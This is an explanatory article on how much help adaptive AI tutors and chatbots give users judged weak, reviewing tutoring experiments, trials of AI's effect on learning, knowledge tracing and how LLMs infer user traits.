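# How much help an adaptive AI should give a user it takes to be weak

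## What it means to give more or less help, and to whom

An adaptive AI system changes what it does to suit the person using it. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce text from a large body of writing, can vary how much help it gives in each reply. Help means any information or work the system supplies, from a nudge to a hint to the finished answer. Choosing how much to give is hardest with a weak user, meaning one the system estimates, rightly or wrongly, to lack the knowledge or skill for the task. A finished answer gets this user past the problem but may teach them nothing, while a hint may teach them something or leave them stuck. Researchers have run experiments on this choice since the 1980s, mostly with software that teaches mathematics and programming. The choice now also arises when people use chatbots for purposes other than learning.

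Suppose a user pastes in a few lines of Python code and writes, "my loop print 9 number not 10, fix please". The loop runs over `range(1, 10)`. Python's `range` counts from the first number up to but not including the second. The University of Waterloo's *Iteration using for in Python (Part 1)* explains this with `range(5, 10)`, which ends at 9. So the user's loop prints 1 to 9, and changing the 10 to 11 fixes it.

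Two very different people could have sent that message. One is in the first week of a programming course and does not yet know what `range` does. The other is an engineer with ten years of experience, mostly in R, a statistics language in which a range includes its last number. The engineer is new to Python and wrote the message in a second language.

### From a nudge to the finished answer

An assistant has many possible replies short of handing over the corrected line. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026), which describes a programming tutor, divides them into eight steps. For the loop, they come out roughly like this:

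| Step | Kind of help | For the loop that stops at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acknowledge and encourage | Tell the user that the loop runs and is nearly right |
| 1 | Restate the problem | Confirm that the output should go from 1 to 10 |
| 2 | Point to the concept | Name `range` as the thing to look up |
| 3 | Ask about the next step | Ask which number `range(1, 10)` produces last |
| 4 | Describe the approach in words | Explain that the second number must be one higher than the last number wanted |
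| 5 | Work through a different problem | Show that `range(1, 6)` gives 1 to 5 |
| 6 | Give code with a gap | `for i in range(1, __):` |
| 7 | Give the full solution | `for i in range(1, 11):` |

The steps measure only how much of the answer the user gets. The engineer might want the corrected line and one sentence of explanation, while the learner might get the same line with two paragraphs on how `range` counts, and both replies would be at step 7. For a bug this small, the steps are also close together, since anyone who understands the example at step 5 more or less has the fix.

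Less revealing help does not reliably teach more, either. In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024) watched 12 beginners think aloud while solving Python exercises. For each request, the software offered four levels of hint: where to look, what to do next in words, example code for a similar step, and the exact code for this step. Among the hints that expert raters judged appropriate, students corrected their code after seeing the similar example in 35 cases (59%), and after seeing the exact code in another 5. Hints in words often failed when the problem was syntax, the exact spelling and punctuation a programming language requires. One student who had forgotten how to write a loop agreed that the verbal hint described her problem, but went straight to the example because she needed the syntax. With 12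 people and one-hour sessions, the study is better evidence of where hints fail than of how much each level teaches.

In practice, LLMs mostly give students full solutions or detailed explanations rather than hints. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) classifies about 14,600 replies to students working on course assignments. More than half gave a complete solution and another 40.3% a detailed explanation, while hints, prompting questions and minimal replies together made up less than 5%. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a paper on training LLMs to teach, argues that turning an LLM into a tutor therefore requires changing what its training rewards.

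### Tutoring systems and the assistance dilemma

Most of the older evidence comes from tutoring systems, programs that set a student exercises in one subject and guide the work on each. Much of it comes from the Cognitive Tutors, a family of these programs from Carnegie Mellon University. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes how they work. The program marks each step right or wrong as the student takes it. It shows a short message when the step matches a common mistake, and gives a hint about what to do next if the student asks. It also chooses problems for each student, using a running estimate of which skills that student has learned.

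A chatbot that receives the message about the loop has only nine words and a snippet of code to go on. The tutoring system, by contrast, set the exercise, holds the solutions and has a record of every earlier step, and its designers could assume that the student was there to learn.

In 2007, Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who both worked on the Cognitive Tutors, reviewed a series of experiments with them and asked what each implied about giving and withholding help. They called the general problem the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short statement from their research centre, defines it as the question of when instruction should give assistance and when it should withhold it. With little help, students must build the knowledge themselves, which is good for learning, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. With a lot of help, they receive information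 they would never have produced alone, but they may engage less and form no lasting memory of it. For example, with little help the learner with the loop could lose an hour checking the wrong line, while with a lot of help the same learner could get a working loop in ten seconds and make the same mistake next week.

Koedinger and Aleven did not offer a general answer. LearnLab observes that the same split runs through the long dispute between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery learning, and does not expect either side to turn out right. It proposes that researchers vary help along specific dimensions and look for the level that suits a given goal and what the student already knows. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), which studies an LLM tutor for chemistry, argues that rules against giving away answers address excessive help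 but offer little guidance on what to do when a student is still stuck after the first hint.

### What the tutor experiments found

One of the experiments behind the 2007 argument compared four versions of a tutor for the programming language LISP. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues describe it in their 1995 review of a decade of Cognitive Tutors. The standard version of the tutor interrupted at each error, displayed an explanation and required an immediate correction. Another only put faulty code in bold and left the student to decide what to do about it. A "demand" version gave feedback when the student asked. The control version gave no advice and only confirmed whether a solution was correct. Students attempted the same exercises over five lessons and then took tests without the tutor.

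Students with any of the three kinds of feedback scored 55%, 55% and 58% on average, and those in the control group 43%. The form of the feedback made no reliable difference to the scores, but it did affect how long students took. Those with immediate feedback finished fastest, in about a third of the time the control group took, and the other two groups fell in between. Anderson and colleagues attribute the control group's lower scores to the exercises it never solved, about a quarter of the total. If they are right, help raised scores by getting students through the exercises, and its timing mainly affected how long the practice took.

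A second comparison with the LISP tutor tested the explanations alone. Some students saw a message about why a step was wrong, while others saw only that it was wrong. Students who had the explanations made fewer errors (15% against 22%) and fixed an error at the first attempt more often (65% against 38%). But on a quiz straight afterwards the two groups scored 90% and 91%, and on the final exam the group with explanations scored 76% against 80%, a gap that could easily be chance. McKendree first got a similar result with a geometry tutor, then rewrote the messages to fit each problem closely, and in her second study found higher final scores as well. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to practice. The LISP students did enough exercises to reach a high level with or without explanations, whereas the geometry students worked through a fixed set of problems and could still have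 misunderstandings when they finished.

A tutor can also help by asking more of the student. Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*, worked with high-school geometry students, who often decided that two angles were equal because they looked equal. In the second of two classroom experiments, one group had to name the theorem behind each step, and the tutor checked the name before letting them go on. The other group solved problems in the usual way. Both groups spent the same time, so the explainers got through only half as many steps, but they did just as well on ordinary problems. They gained more on questions that asked for reasons and on trick questions that did not contain enough information to solve. The trick questions are better evidence that the explainers understood more, because they were new to both groups, while the explainers had already practised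 giving reasons.

Checking the explanations seems to have been essential. Koedinger and colleagues report that students mostly ignored requests to type explanations in their own words when a version of the tutor gave no feedback on them. An assistant that asks the learner why the loop stops at 9 should therefore be ready to respond to whatever the learner answers.

Trials often express gaps like these in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 1 SD to about the 84th. In an early trial of the geometry tutor, students who had both the software and a teacher from the project completed just over five proofs out of eight, against just over three in the comparison groups, a gap of 1 SD. If the scores had spread twice as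 widely, the same gap would have been half an SD. Anderson and colleagues distrust the unit because the spread depends on the test's design and on who takes it. They would rather fix a level of mastery and compare how long students take to reach it.

### What "weak" can mean

A system that classes the writer of the loop message as weak could be detecting any of several weaknesses. A person can have one without the others, and each may call for different help.

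Prior knowledge is what the user already knows of the subject. The first-week learner has almost none, while the engineer is missing one fact about Python. Shrestha, Barik and Parnin (2018), in *It's Like Python But*, argue that learning materials tend to treat experienced programmers as novices when they learn a new language, and that this gets in their way. Their tool taught R to Python programmers by comparing it with Python and warning them where an old habit would mislead. All 20 participants scored higher afterwards. None could say beforehand how to select the first row of a table in R, and all could at the end. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the tool works better than an ordinary lesson, and some participants found the explanations too long. Still, it suggests that the engineer could use a remark that Python, unlike R, leaves out the end of the range. A beginner's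 lesson on loops could even hold the engineer back, because strong guidance helps beginners but can hinder people who know more, a finding known as expertise reversal.

Low general attainment is a broader weakness, shown by poor results across a whole course or at school. Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, gave each of 55 students one of the four LISP tutors for the first two lessons of a course, and used scores on the later tests as a measure of ability. Average scores after the two lessons did not differ reliably between versions. But a 10-point gap between two students on the later tests corresponded to a gap after the first lessons of about 7 points with immediate feedback and about 13 with no tutor. Weaker students seem to have depended more on the help. However, the groups were small and poorly matched, and the immediate-feedback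 group had the lowest raw average (55%, against 70% with no tutor). The narrower gap may be partly due to strong students doing worse under constant correction.

Fluency in the language of the conversation is also separate from skill at the task. The grammar of "my loop print 9 number" is evidence about the writer's English but not about their programming. LLMs do not distinguish the two very well. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert et al., 2024), which draws on more than 12,000 annotations from 124 people, found that the quality of answers varied with whether the user was a native English speaker. Quality fell further for non-native speakers when the model recognised, or had been told, that they were non-native.

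In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made versions of the same requests at different levels of English and gave them to 34 open-weight models. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly did not carry over into the replies, but poor organisation and vocabulary did. Each extra point for one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, on a five-point scale. The effect of any one aspect is small, but a writer who is weak in several loses on each. They tested writing tasks and left out programming, so the size of any penalty on the loop message is unknown. A less fluent writer needs plain sentences, or a reply in their own language, with the technical content left whole.

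Low confidence can keep a student from using a good hint. Xiao and colleagues describe two students who received the same hint, to filter the data for women before counting. One reread the exercise, saw that she had misread it and fixed her code. The other read the hint aloud, never went back to the exercise and stayed stuck. The researchers attributed this to anxiety about finishing and low motivation to learn, though they were inferring from one person's behaviour. Frequent correction may not reassure such a student either. In Corbett and Anderson's experiment, students with immediate feedback rated the exercises 4.1 out of 7 for difficulty, while students with no tutor rated the same exercises 2.8. Corbett and Anderson suggest that people judge difficulty by how often their mistakes are pointed out.

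Finally, some users judge badly when they need help, and may ask too rarely or too soon. Of the 11 students who could ask the LISP tutor to check their code at any time, only 3 ever did. The anxious student in the Xiao study asked for hints before reading the question. An AI that helped only when asked, and then always in full, would fail both the silent students and the anxious one. The "fix please" in the loop message is also ambiguous. An engineer who writes it may be sensibly handing over a trivial repair, while a learner may be in the habit of asking before trying.

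## Finding out whether the user wants to learn or to finish a task

Either person who might have sent the message about the loop could use the corrected line. The engineer needs nothing more, but the learner may have to write loops in an exam next month, and copying the line could replace the practice they need for it. An assistant therefore needs some idea of what the user wants before it decides how much to help.

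Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the distinction classical and cites Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) for it. The paper cautions that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. A single chat has the same limitation, because it can end with a working loop and a thank-you whether or not the learner could write the next loop alone.

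Help that improves a user's current work can reduce what they are able to do later, but that loss matters only if they want the skill or will need it. An engineer who will never use Python again loses nothing by not learning how `range` counts. So weakness at a task is not by itself a reason to teach it. The harder cases are users who ask for the answer but will need the skill, and most of the trials below are about them.

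### What people could do once the AI was gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known case of lost learning, from a large high school in Turkey where nearly a thousand pupils received different kinds of help with mathematics. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions, each with a lecture, practice, and then an exam on the same kinds of problem without laptops, books or notes. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which had the same interface but was given the correct solutions in advance and instructed to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

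During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as it. Judging by the chat logs, this may be because most pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the right ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of these two differences. A model that made fewer mistakes might have done less harm.

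*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after using AI, even though it had the correct answers. The researchers ran three online trials with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

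In the first trial, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked without it solved 74% and skipped 11%. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and a weak participant with AI could pass that check by copying. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. The second trial screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD. The test had three problems, so this gap was less than a fifth of a problem per person. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been due to chance. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found larger gaps than the second, with 76% against 89% solved and 8% against 1% skipped. The evidence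 that AI makes people give up sooner is therefore less consistent than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems.

Experience in a field does not seem to prevent the loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solutions. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 SD). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to the unassisted group having met more errors and fixed them alone. The assisted group was not reliably faster either, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second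 task and nobody with it did. These programmers resemble the engineer with the loop.

By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI. It gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. About half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account already open on the computer. Everyone then took a short test without aids. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the other group, which averaged 56%. On a surprise second test a week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead, and they also wrote somewhat better essays without AI.

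Both gains are less certain than they look. A larger share of students with AI than without broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. No one broke the rules on the test a week later, but a gap as large as the one on that test would appear by chance about 7 times in 100 if AI made no difference. However, roughly three in ten of the students allowed to use AI never did, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than these averages.

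### Why the results differ

The trials set up the choice between learning and finishing in quite different ways.

| Trial | Time allowed | What people without AI had | Later unaided work of those with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | A practice period in class | Textbook and notes | 17% lower with the unrestricted chatbot; no clear difference with the guarded one |
| Liu and colleagues | A set number of problems | The correct answer after each mistake | 0.20 to 0.45 SD lower |
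| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes, as fast as possible | Instructions with examples | 0.74 SD lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes, nearly all of it used | Web search, Wikipedia, a library site | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD after a week |

Contractor and Reyes emphasize study time. AI can change both how long people study and how much they learn per minute, and a trial that lets people stop early mixes the two effects. Their own students spent about 33 minutes with or without AI, though those with AI shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many would have stopped sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same.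 Time cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Shen and Tamkin's assisted programmers spent about as long as the others and still learned less.

What people asked the AI to do seems to matter more. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the students who used AI had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Graders rated the delegated essays 1.5 SD above those of the group without AI. A week later, writing alone, the students who had delegated did slightly worse than that group, and their test scores were 0.24 SD below it. Students who had asked for explanations still scored 0.24 SD above it on the test. Only about six students delegated everything, so their test result could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why they lost their advantage in essays.

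Liu and colleagues saw a similar split in their second trial. Of the people given the AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and that choice may reflect ability or motivation. Those who had the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, even though they practised in much the same way as people who never had it, so the gap between these two groups is probably due to differences in the people themselves.

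Experiments that assign people to a way of using AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards explanation or effort and let others use the same tool freely. In four of them, the steered learners scored higher afterwards, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. One of the four is Bastani and colleagues' experiment with two chatbots, where the difference was 0.18 SD. The other two experiments found no clear gain in knowledge or exam scores.

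Rewards may explain why people delegated in some trials and asked questions in others. Contractor and Reyes model a student who can put effort into reading and writing, both of which build knowledge and improve the essay. When AI explains things, the student learns more from each minute of reading, and so reads more. When AI writes the essay, the student's own knowledge no longer improves it, so a student who cares mostly about the essay writes and reads less. In the model, the more a student values knowledge, the better the AI's essay has to be before the student delegates. Contractor and Reyes gave their participants lottery tickets for correct test answers and told them that the main task was to learn. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee with no penalty for wrong answers, and Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked for speed. In the Turkish school, the practice problems counted towards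 the grade, which rewarded copying.

The comparison group affects the size of every result. Contractor and Reyes compared AI with searching the web, which can be slow. In the fraction trials, people without AI saw the correct answer after each mistake, and trying problems and then checking the answers is an effective way to learn. Some other trials compare a chatbot with taking notes or with a good class, so they measure only whether the chatbot beats those. The tests also differed. People can answer a question about how carbon capture works by remembering an explanation, but solving fractions or finding a bug takes practice, which they miss when AI gives them the answer. None of the four trials varied the kind of test, so this explanation is a guess, but it would suggest more caution when a user asks an AI to fix a loop than when they ask it to explain one.

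### What happens to weaker users

This evidence doesn't settle what happens to people who start out behind. Contractor and Reyes's students knew little about their topics, but they were strong academically, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable, but they didn't test this.

In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, and then a further exercise that everyone did without one. On the business problem, the more educated scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated among those working without AI. With AI the gap was 0.139 SD, about three-quarters smaller. A gap reappeared in the unaided exercise, but Contractor and Reyes, summarising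 the trial, say that less educated participants kept some of their gains.

Full help may be most valuable to less educated users who need to get something done, but they may still be unable to do the task alone afterwards. Participants who used the assistant heavily produced good work however much effort they put in, but only those who also made a sustained effort scored substantially higher unaided. Participants chose how much effort to make, so the more motivated may have done better anyway. Good work produced with a lot of help shows very little about what its author could do alone.

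Junior lawyers are weak in a different way, because they are highly educated but short of experience. Autor, in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a trial that gave patent lawyers at several levels of expertise an AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, with training in how to use it. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers did better in later work done without the tool, but junior lawyers did not. One possible reason is that senior lawyers know enough to see why a suggested draft is better than their own. If so, giving a junior lawyer the same draft without explaining why it works would get the patent written but teach little.

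Inexperienced users can still benefit, however. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, covers a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better later, even without it. Schwarcz says legal training teaches people to ask follow-up questions and challenge answers. A weak user who does neither may get less from the same tool. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) adds that the students' tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

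### Reading the purpose from the conversation

The most useful sign is what the user says. "Just give me the line" or "don't tell me, I want to work it out" is usually enough to tell whether they want to finish the task or learn, but "fix please" is not.

Coursework can usually be recognised by details such as a numbered exercise, a mark scheme or starter code with gaps. These suggest that the user will need the skill even if they have asked only for the answer, though a teacher preparing an answer key would paste the same text. A repeated question is another sign. Liu and colleagues begin their paper with a mentor whose student keeps bringing one more coding problem, until the mentor realises that the student is learning only to rely on help. If the writer of the loop message returns twice in a week with loops that stop one short, they evidently use the skill, and the earlier corrections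 have not taught it.

A deadline suggests that the user wants to finish the task. Someone whose report is due in ten minutes needs the working line first, but they can still learn from an explanation afterward. Two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about what it had written. They averaged 86% on the quiz, while four who only had it write the code averaged 39%. The groups are tiny, but both began by asking for code, which shows how little an assistant can tell from a first message. Another four asked questions during the first task and had the assistant write everything in the second, so an assistant that had classed them as learners at the start would have been wrong half an hour later.

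Language models can recognise these patterns fairly well in finished conversations. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant and an LLM label the same conversations, and the two agreed in 87% of cases on whether the AI had done work for the student and in 82% on whether it had worked with the student. But the labels describe what students did with the AI, which may differ from what they wanted, and an assistant has to decide how to help before the conversation ends.

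When the signs are unclear, the assistant can ask. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely each purpose is and how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose a user asks for a program that reads a file of marks and prints the averages, and there is a 20% chance that they are trying to learn. Suppose also that a learner who is handed the finished program loses the equivalent of an hour's practice, and that someone who only wants the program loses ten minutes if given hints. Users then lose 12 minutes on average if the assistant always hands over the program (20% of 60), and 8 if it always gives hints (80% of 10). Asking a question that takes half a minute to read and answer is better than either. If the chance of a learner were 1 in 200, users would lose only 18 seconds on average from being handed the program, so asking would waste more time than it saved.

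The numbers are invented, but real differences can be about this large. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports a trial with 400 adults in which an AI tutor that guided people to correct their own mistakes raised later scores by 0.24 SD compared with written explanations, but took nearly twice as long. The extra time may be worthwhile for someone with an exam ahead, but someone who needs one equation once would gain nothing from it.

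Often one reply can serve both purposes well enough that the AI doesn't need to ask. In the loop example, it can give the corrected line and one sentence saying that `range` stops before its second number. That takes the engineer a few seconds to read and gives the learner most of what they need. Asking is worthwhile when no such reply exists, as with a whole assignment, where a finished program leaves the learner nothing to practise but a hint doesn't give the other user a program they can run.

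The assistant should ask something the user can answer reliably. People are poor judges of what they have learned. The pupils with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, but did worse in the exam. People also under-report how much they delegate. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 17% of the students allowed AI said they had used it to draft text, but 29% had done so according to the logs. It is therefore safer to ask "Is this for a course?" or "Will you need to write these yourself later?" than "Do you understand it now?". For a user with limited English, the question should also be short and free of jargon. None of these trials tested whether asking improves what people learn, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic above. Even a clear answer may leave a conflict, because a student can say that the exam is on Friday and still want only the solution. Whether the assistant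 may then put learning above the request depends on how much say the user should have.

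## Estimating what the user can do

How much help a user needs depends on what they can already do, and an assistant has to infer that from what they write. For the loop, it only has to infer whether the user knows that `range` stops before its second number. Tutoring systems can infer this kind of thing fairly well from scored exercises. A chatbot seldom has scored exercises, so it relies on weaker evidence, including its own unprompted guesses about the user.

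### Knowledge tracing

The standard method in tutoring systems is knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson developed for a programming tutor and described in full in 1995. For each skill, the tutor stores the probability that the student has learned it and updates that probability after every attempt. The calculation needs four parameters, which designers usually estimate from the records of earlier students. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) lists the parameters and the equations.

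| Parameter | The probability that... | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | the student has the skill before the first exercise | 0.30 |
| Learning | a student who lacks the skill picks it up during an attempt | 0.15 |
| Guess | a student who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway | 0.20 |
| Slip | a student who has the skill makes a mistake | 0.10 |

Suppose the course asks for a loop that prints 1 to 5, and a student writes `range(1, 5)`, which stops at 4. Of 100 students like this one, 30 have the skill and 3 of those slip. Of the 70 who lack it, 56 fail to guess the right answer. So 59 students get the exercise wrong and only 3 of them have the skill, which makes the new estimate that this student has it 3/59, or about 0.05. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability with new evidence. The tutor then adds 15% of the remaining 0.95 to allow for the chance that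 the attempt taught the student the skill, which brings the estimate to 0.19.

If the student had written `range(1, 6)`, the tutor would have compared the 27 students who have the skill and don't slip with the 14 who lack it and guess correctly. That gives 27/41, or 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.71. In general, if L is the current estimate, G the guess rate, S the slip rate and T the learning rate:

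- after a right answer, L becomes L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- after a wrong answer, L becomes LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
- the learning step then turns that new L into L + (1 − L)T

The result is the starting point for the next attempt. A second right answer raises the estimate from 0.71 to 0.93, and a third raises it to 0.99. A wrong answer at 0.93 lowers it only to 0.68, because a student who has just been right twice may well have slipped. The equations in van de Sande's paper imply that after a long run of wrong answers the estimate settles above zero, here at 0.17, since the method assumes that every attempt has some chance of teaching the skill. That assumption is generous to a student who keeps repeating the same mistake. The paper also shows that the guess and slip rates must add up to less than 1, or a right answer would lower the estimate.

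### What the estimate leaves out

The number covers only one skill. A student at 0.99 on `range` may still be unable to plan a program, so the tutor needs a separate estimate for each skill it teaches. The method also assumes that students never forget, which is reasonable within a lesson but less so when someone returns after six months.

A harder problem is that the parameters describe the skill, so every student gets the same ones. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, followed 25 students through the start of a programming course. The tutor set 40 exercises, then added more until the estimate for every rule reached 0.95, its definition of mastery. Students needed 23 extra exercises on average, ranging from 1 to 49. The estimates predicted fairly well which steps students would get right, with a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual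 accuracy. But students who had needed more exercises to reach 0.95 did worse on the quiz afterwards (a correlation of −0.44), although all of them had met the same mastery criterion for the same rules.

Corbett and Anderson suggest that using the same parameters for every student may make the tutor too optimistic about students who struggle and too pessimistic about those who do well. When they fitted the parameters separately for students with high and low quiz scores, average initial knowledge was 0.63 for the high scorers and 0.49 for the low scorers. They also mention other possible reasons, such as differences in how students prepared for the quiz. If they are right about the parameters, though, the errors mainly hurt weak students. In the example above, a student whose real chance of knowing the skill at the start was 0.10 should get an estimate of 0.43 after one right answer, but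 the tutor would record 0.71 and move on sooner.

Hints make the estimate less reliable, because they change what an answer shows about the user. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an introduction to the method, tutors usually count only the first attempt at each exercise and treat a request for help as a wrong answer. If an engineer asked for a hint to save time, their estimate would therefore fall from 0.30 to 0.19, just as it would for a beginner who has no idea. In a chat, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the user. If the assistant explains that `range` leaves out its last number, and the user then pastes a working loop, scoring that as an ordinary right answer would credit the user with knowledge that came from the hint.

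The AI could avoid this by raising the guess rate for any answer that follows help. If a hint is so revealing that people without the skill succeed 90% of the time, as often as people who have it, a right answer leaves the estimate at 0.30 before the learning step. The AI could then tell whether the user had learned anything only if they wrote the next loop without help.

### Whether a language model can keep the estimate

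An LLM could in principle judge a student directly from the record, without the equations. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared this approach with deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the four parameters with a neural network trained on many students' answers. They used about 450,000 answers from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform for schools, and tested how well each method predicted whether a student would get the next question right. The test covered 724 students whose records had not been used in training.

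The LLM was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Hooshyar and colleagues tested it both as supplied and after further training on the same kind of records. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Deep knowledge tracing | Llama 3 as supplied | Llama 3 after further training |
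|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Low performers recognised | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| Average change between attempts | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Before further training, the LLM missed four in five low performers, so a tutor relying on it would often have given too little help to the students who needed most. Further training fixed much of that but took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while the specialised network trained in under a minute. The further training also made the LLM's estimates jumpier. In one record, a student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, but the model's estimate fell to 50% after the second before rising to 85%.

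An update goes in the wrong direction when the estimate falls after a right answer or rises after a wrong one. The LLM as supplied did this half the time, no better than chance. Hooshyar and colleagues present the specialised network as updating in the right direction, but it went wrong 41% of the time, which is not much better. Ordinary knowledge tracing with sensible parameters always raises the estimate after a right answer. The LLM as supplied and the specialised network were also least reliable near the start of a student's record, which is when a chatbot usually has to choose its help. Even the specialised network got about 30% of its predictions wrong there.

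The comparison put the LLM at a disadvantage because it saw question numbers, skill names and right or wrong marks, but not the questions or what students wrote. Hooshyar and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 and GLM-4, given that text, matched specialised networks at predicting the next answer. The LLM in the comparison, Llama 3 8B, is also far weaker than current models. The result is better evidence against asking a small LLM to keep a running score than against using one to read a student's work. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend combining LLMs with tracing models, and describe a system by Scarlatos and colleagues in which an LLM labels the turns of a tutoring conversation and a tracing model does the arithmetic. A chatbot could do the same, though it would need enough turns to label.

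### What a chatbot infers about its user

An LLM can form a broad judgement of its user from only a few unscored messages. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo rate users' expertise from novice to expert in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It also rated how expert a user the assistant seemed to assume, based on the assistant's side of each conversation, which is useful for finding conversations pitched at the wrong level. But it only included conversations in which each side wrote at least twice, and one rating for a whole conversation cannot show whether someone knows where `range` stops.

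Chatbots also seem to estimate their users' traits without being told to. Chen and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024 with Llama-2-Chat-13B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the numbers inside a model as it processes text, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 for probes that read the model's state after a prompt about the user, and 0.91 to 0.96 for probes that read it at the end of the user's message. Chen and colleagues used the second kind to change the model's estimates. They also built a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let users change them. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

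The accuracies are weaker evidence than they look. *How High Is 0.6?* predicted the same four traits from short runs of words and letters, without a language model, and scored 0.91 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-played users, whose messages contained the cues. A probe could therefore score well by picking up the wording, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model had combined the cues into a picture of the user. Changing the model's internal state and seeing whether its replies change is a better test, because the wording stays the same.

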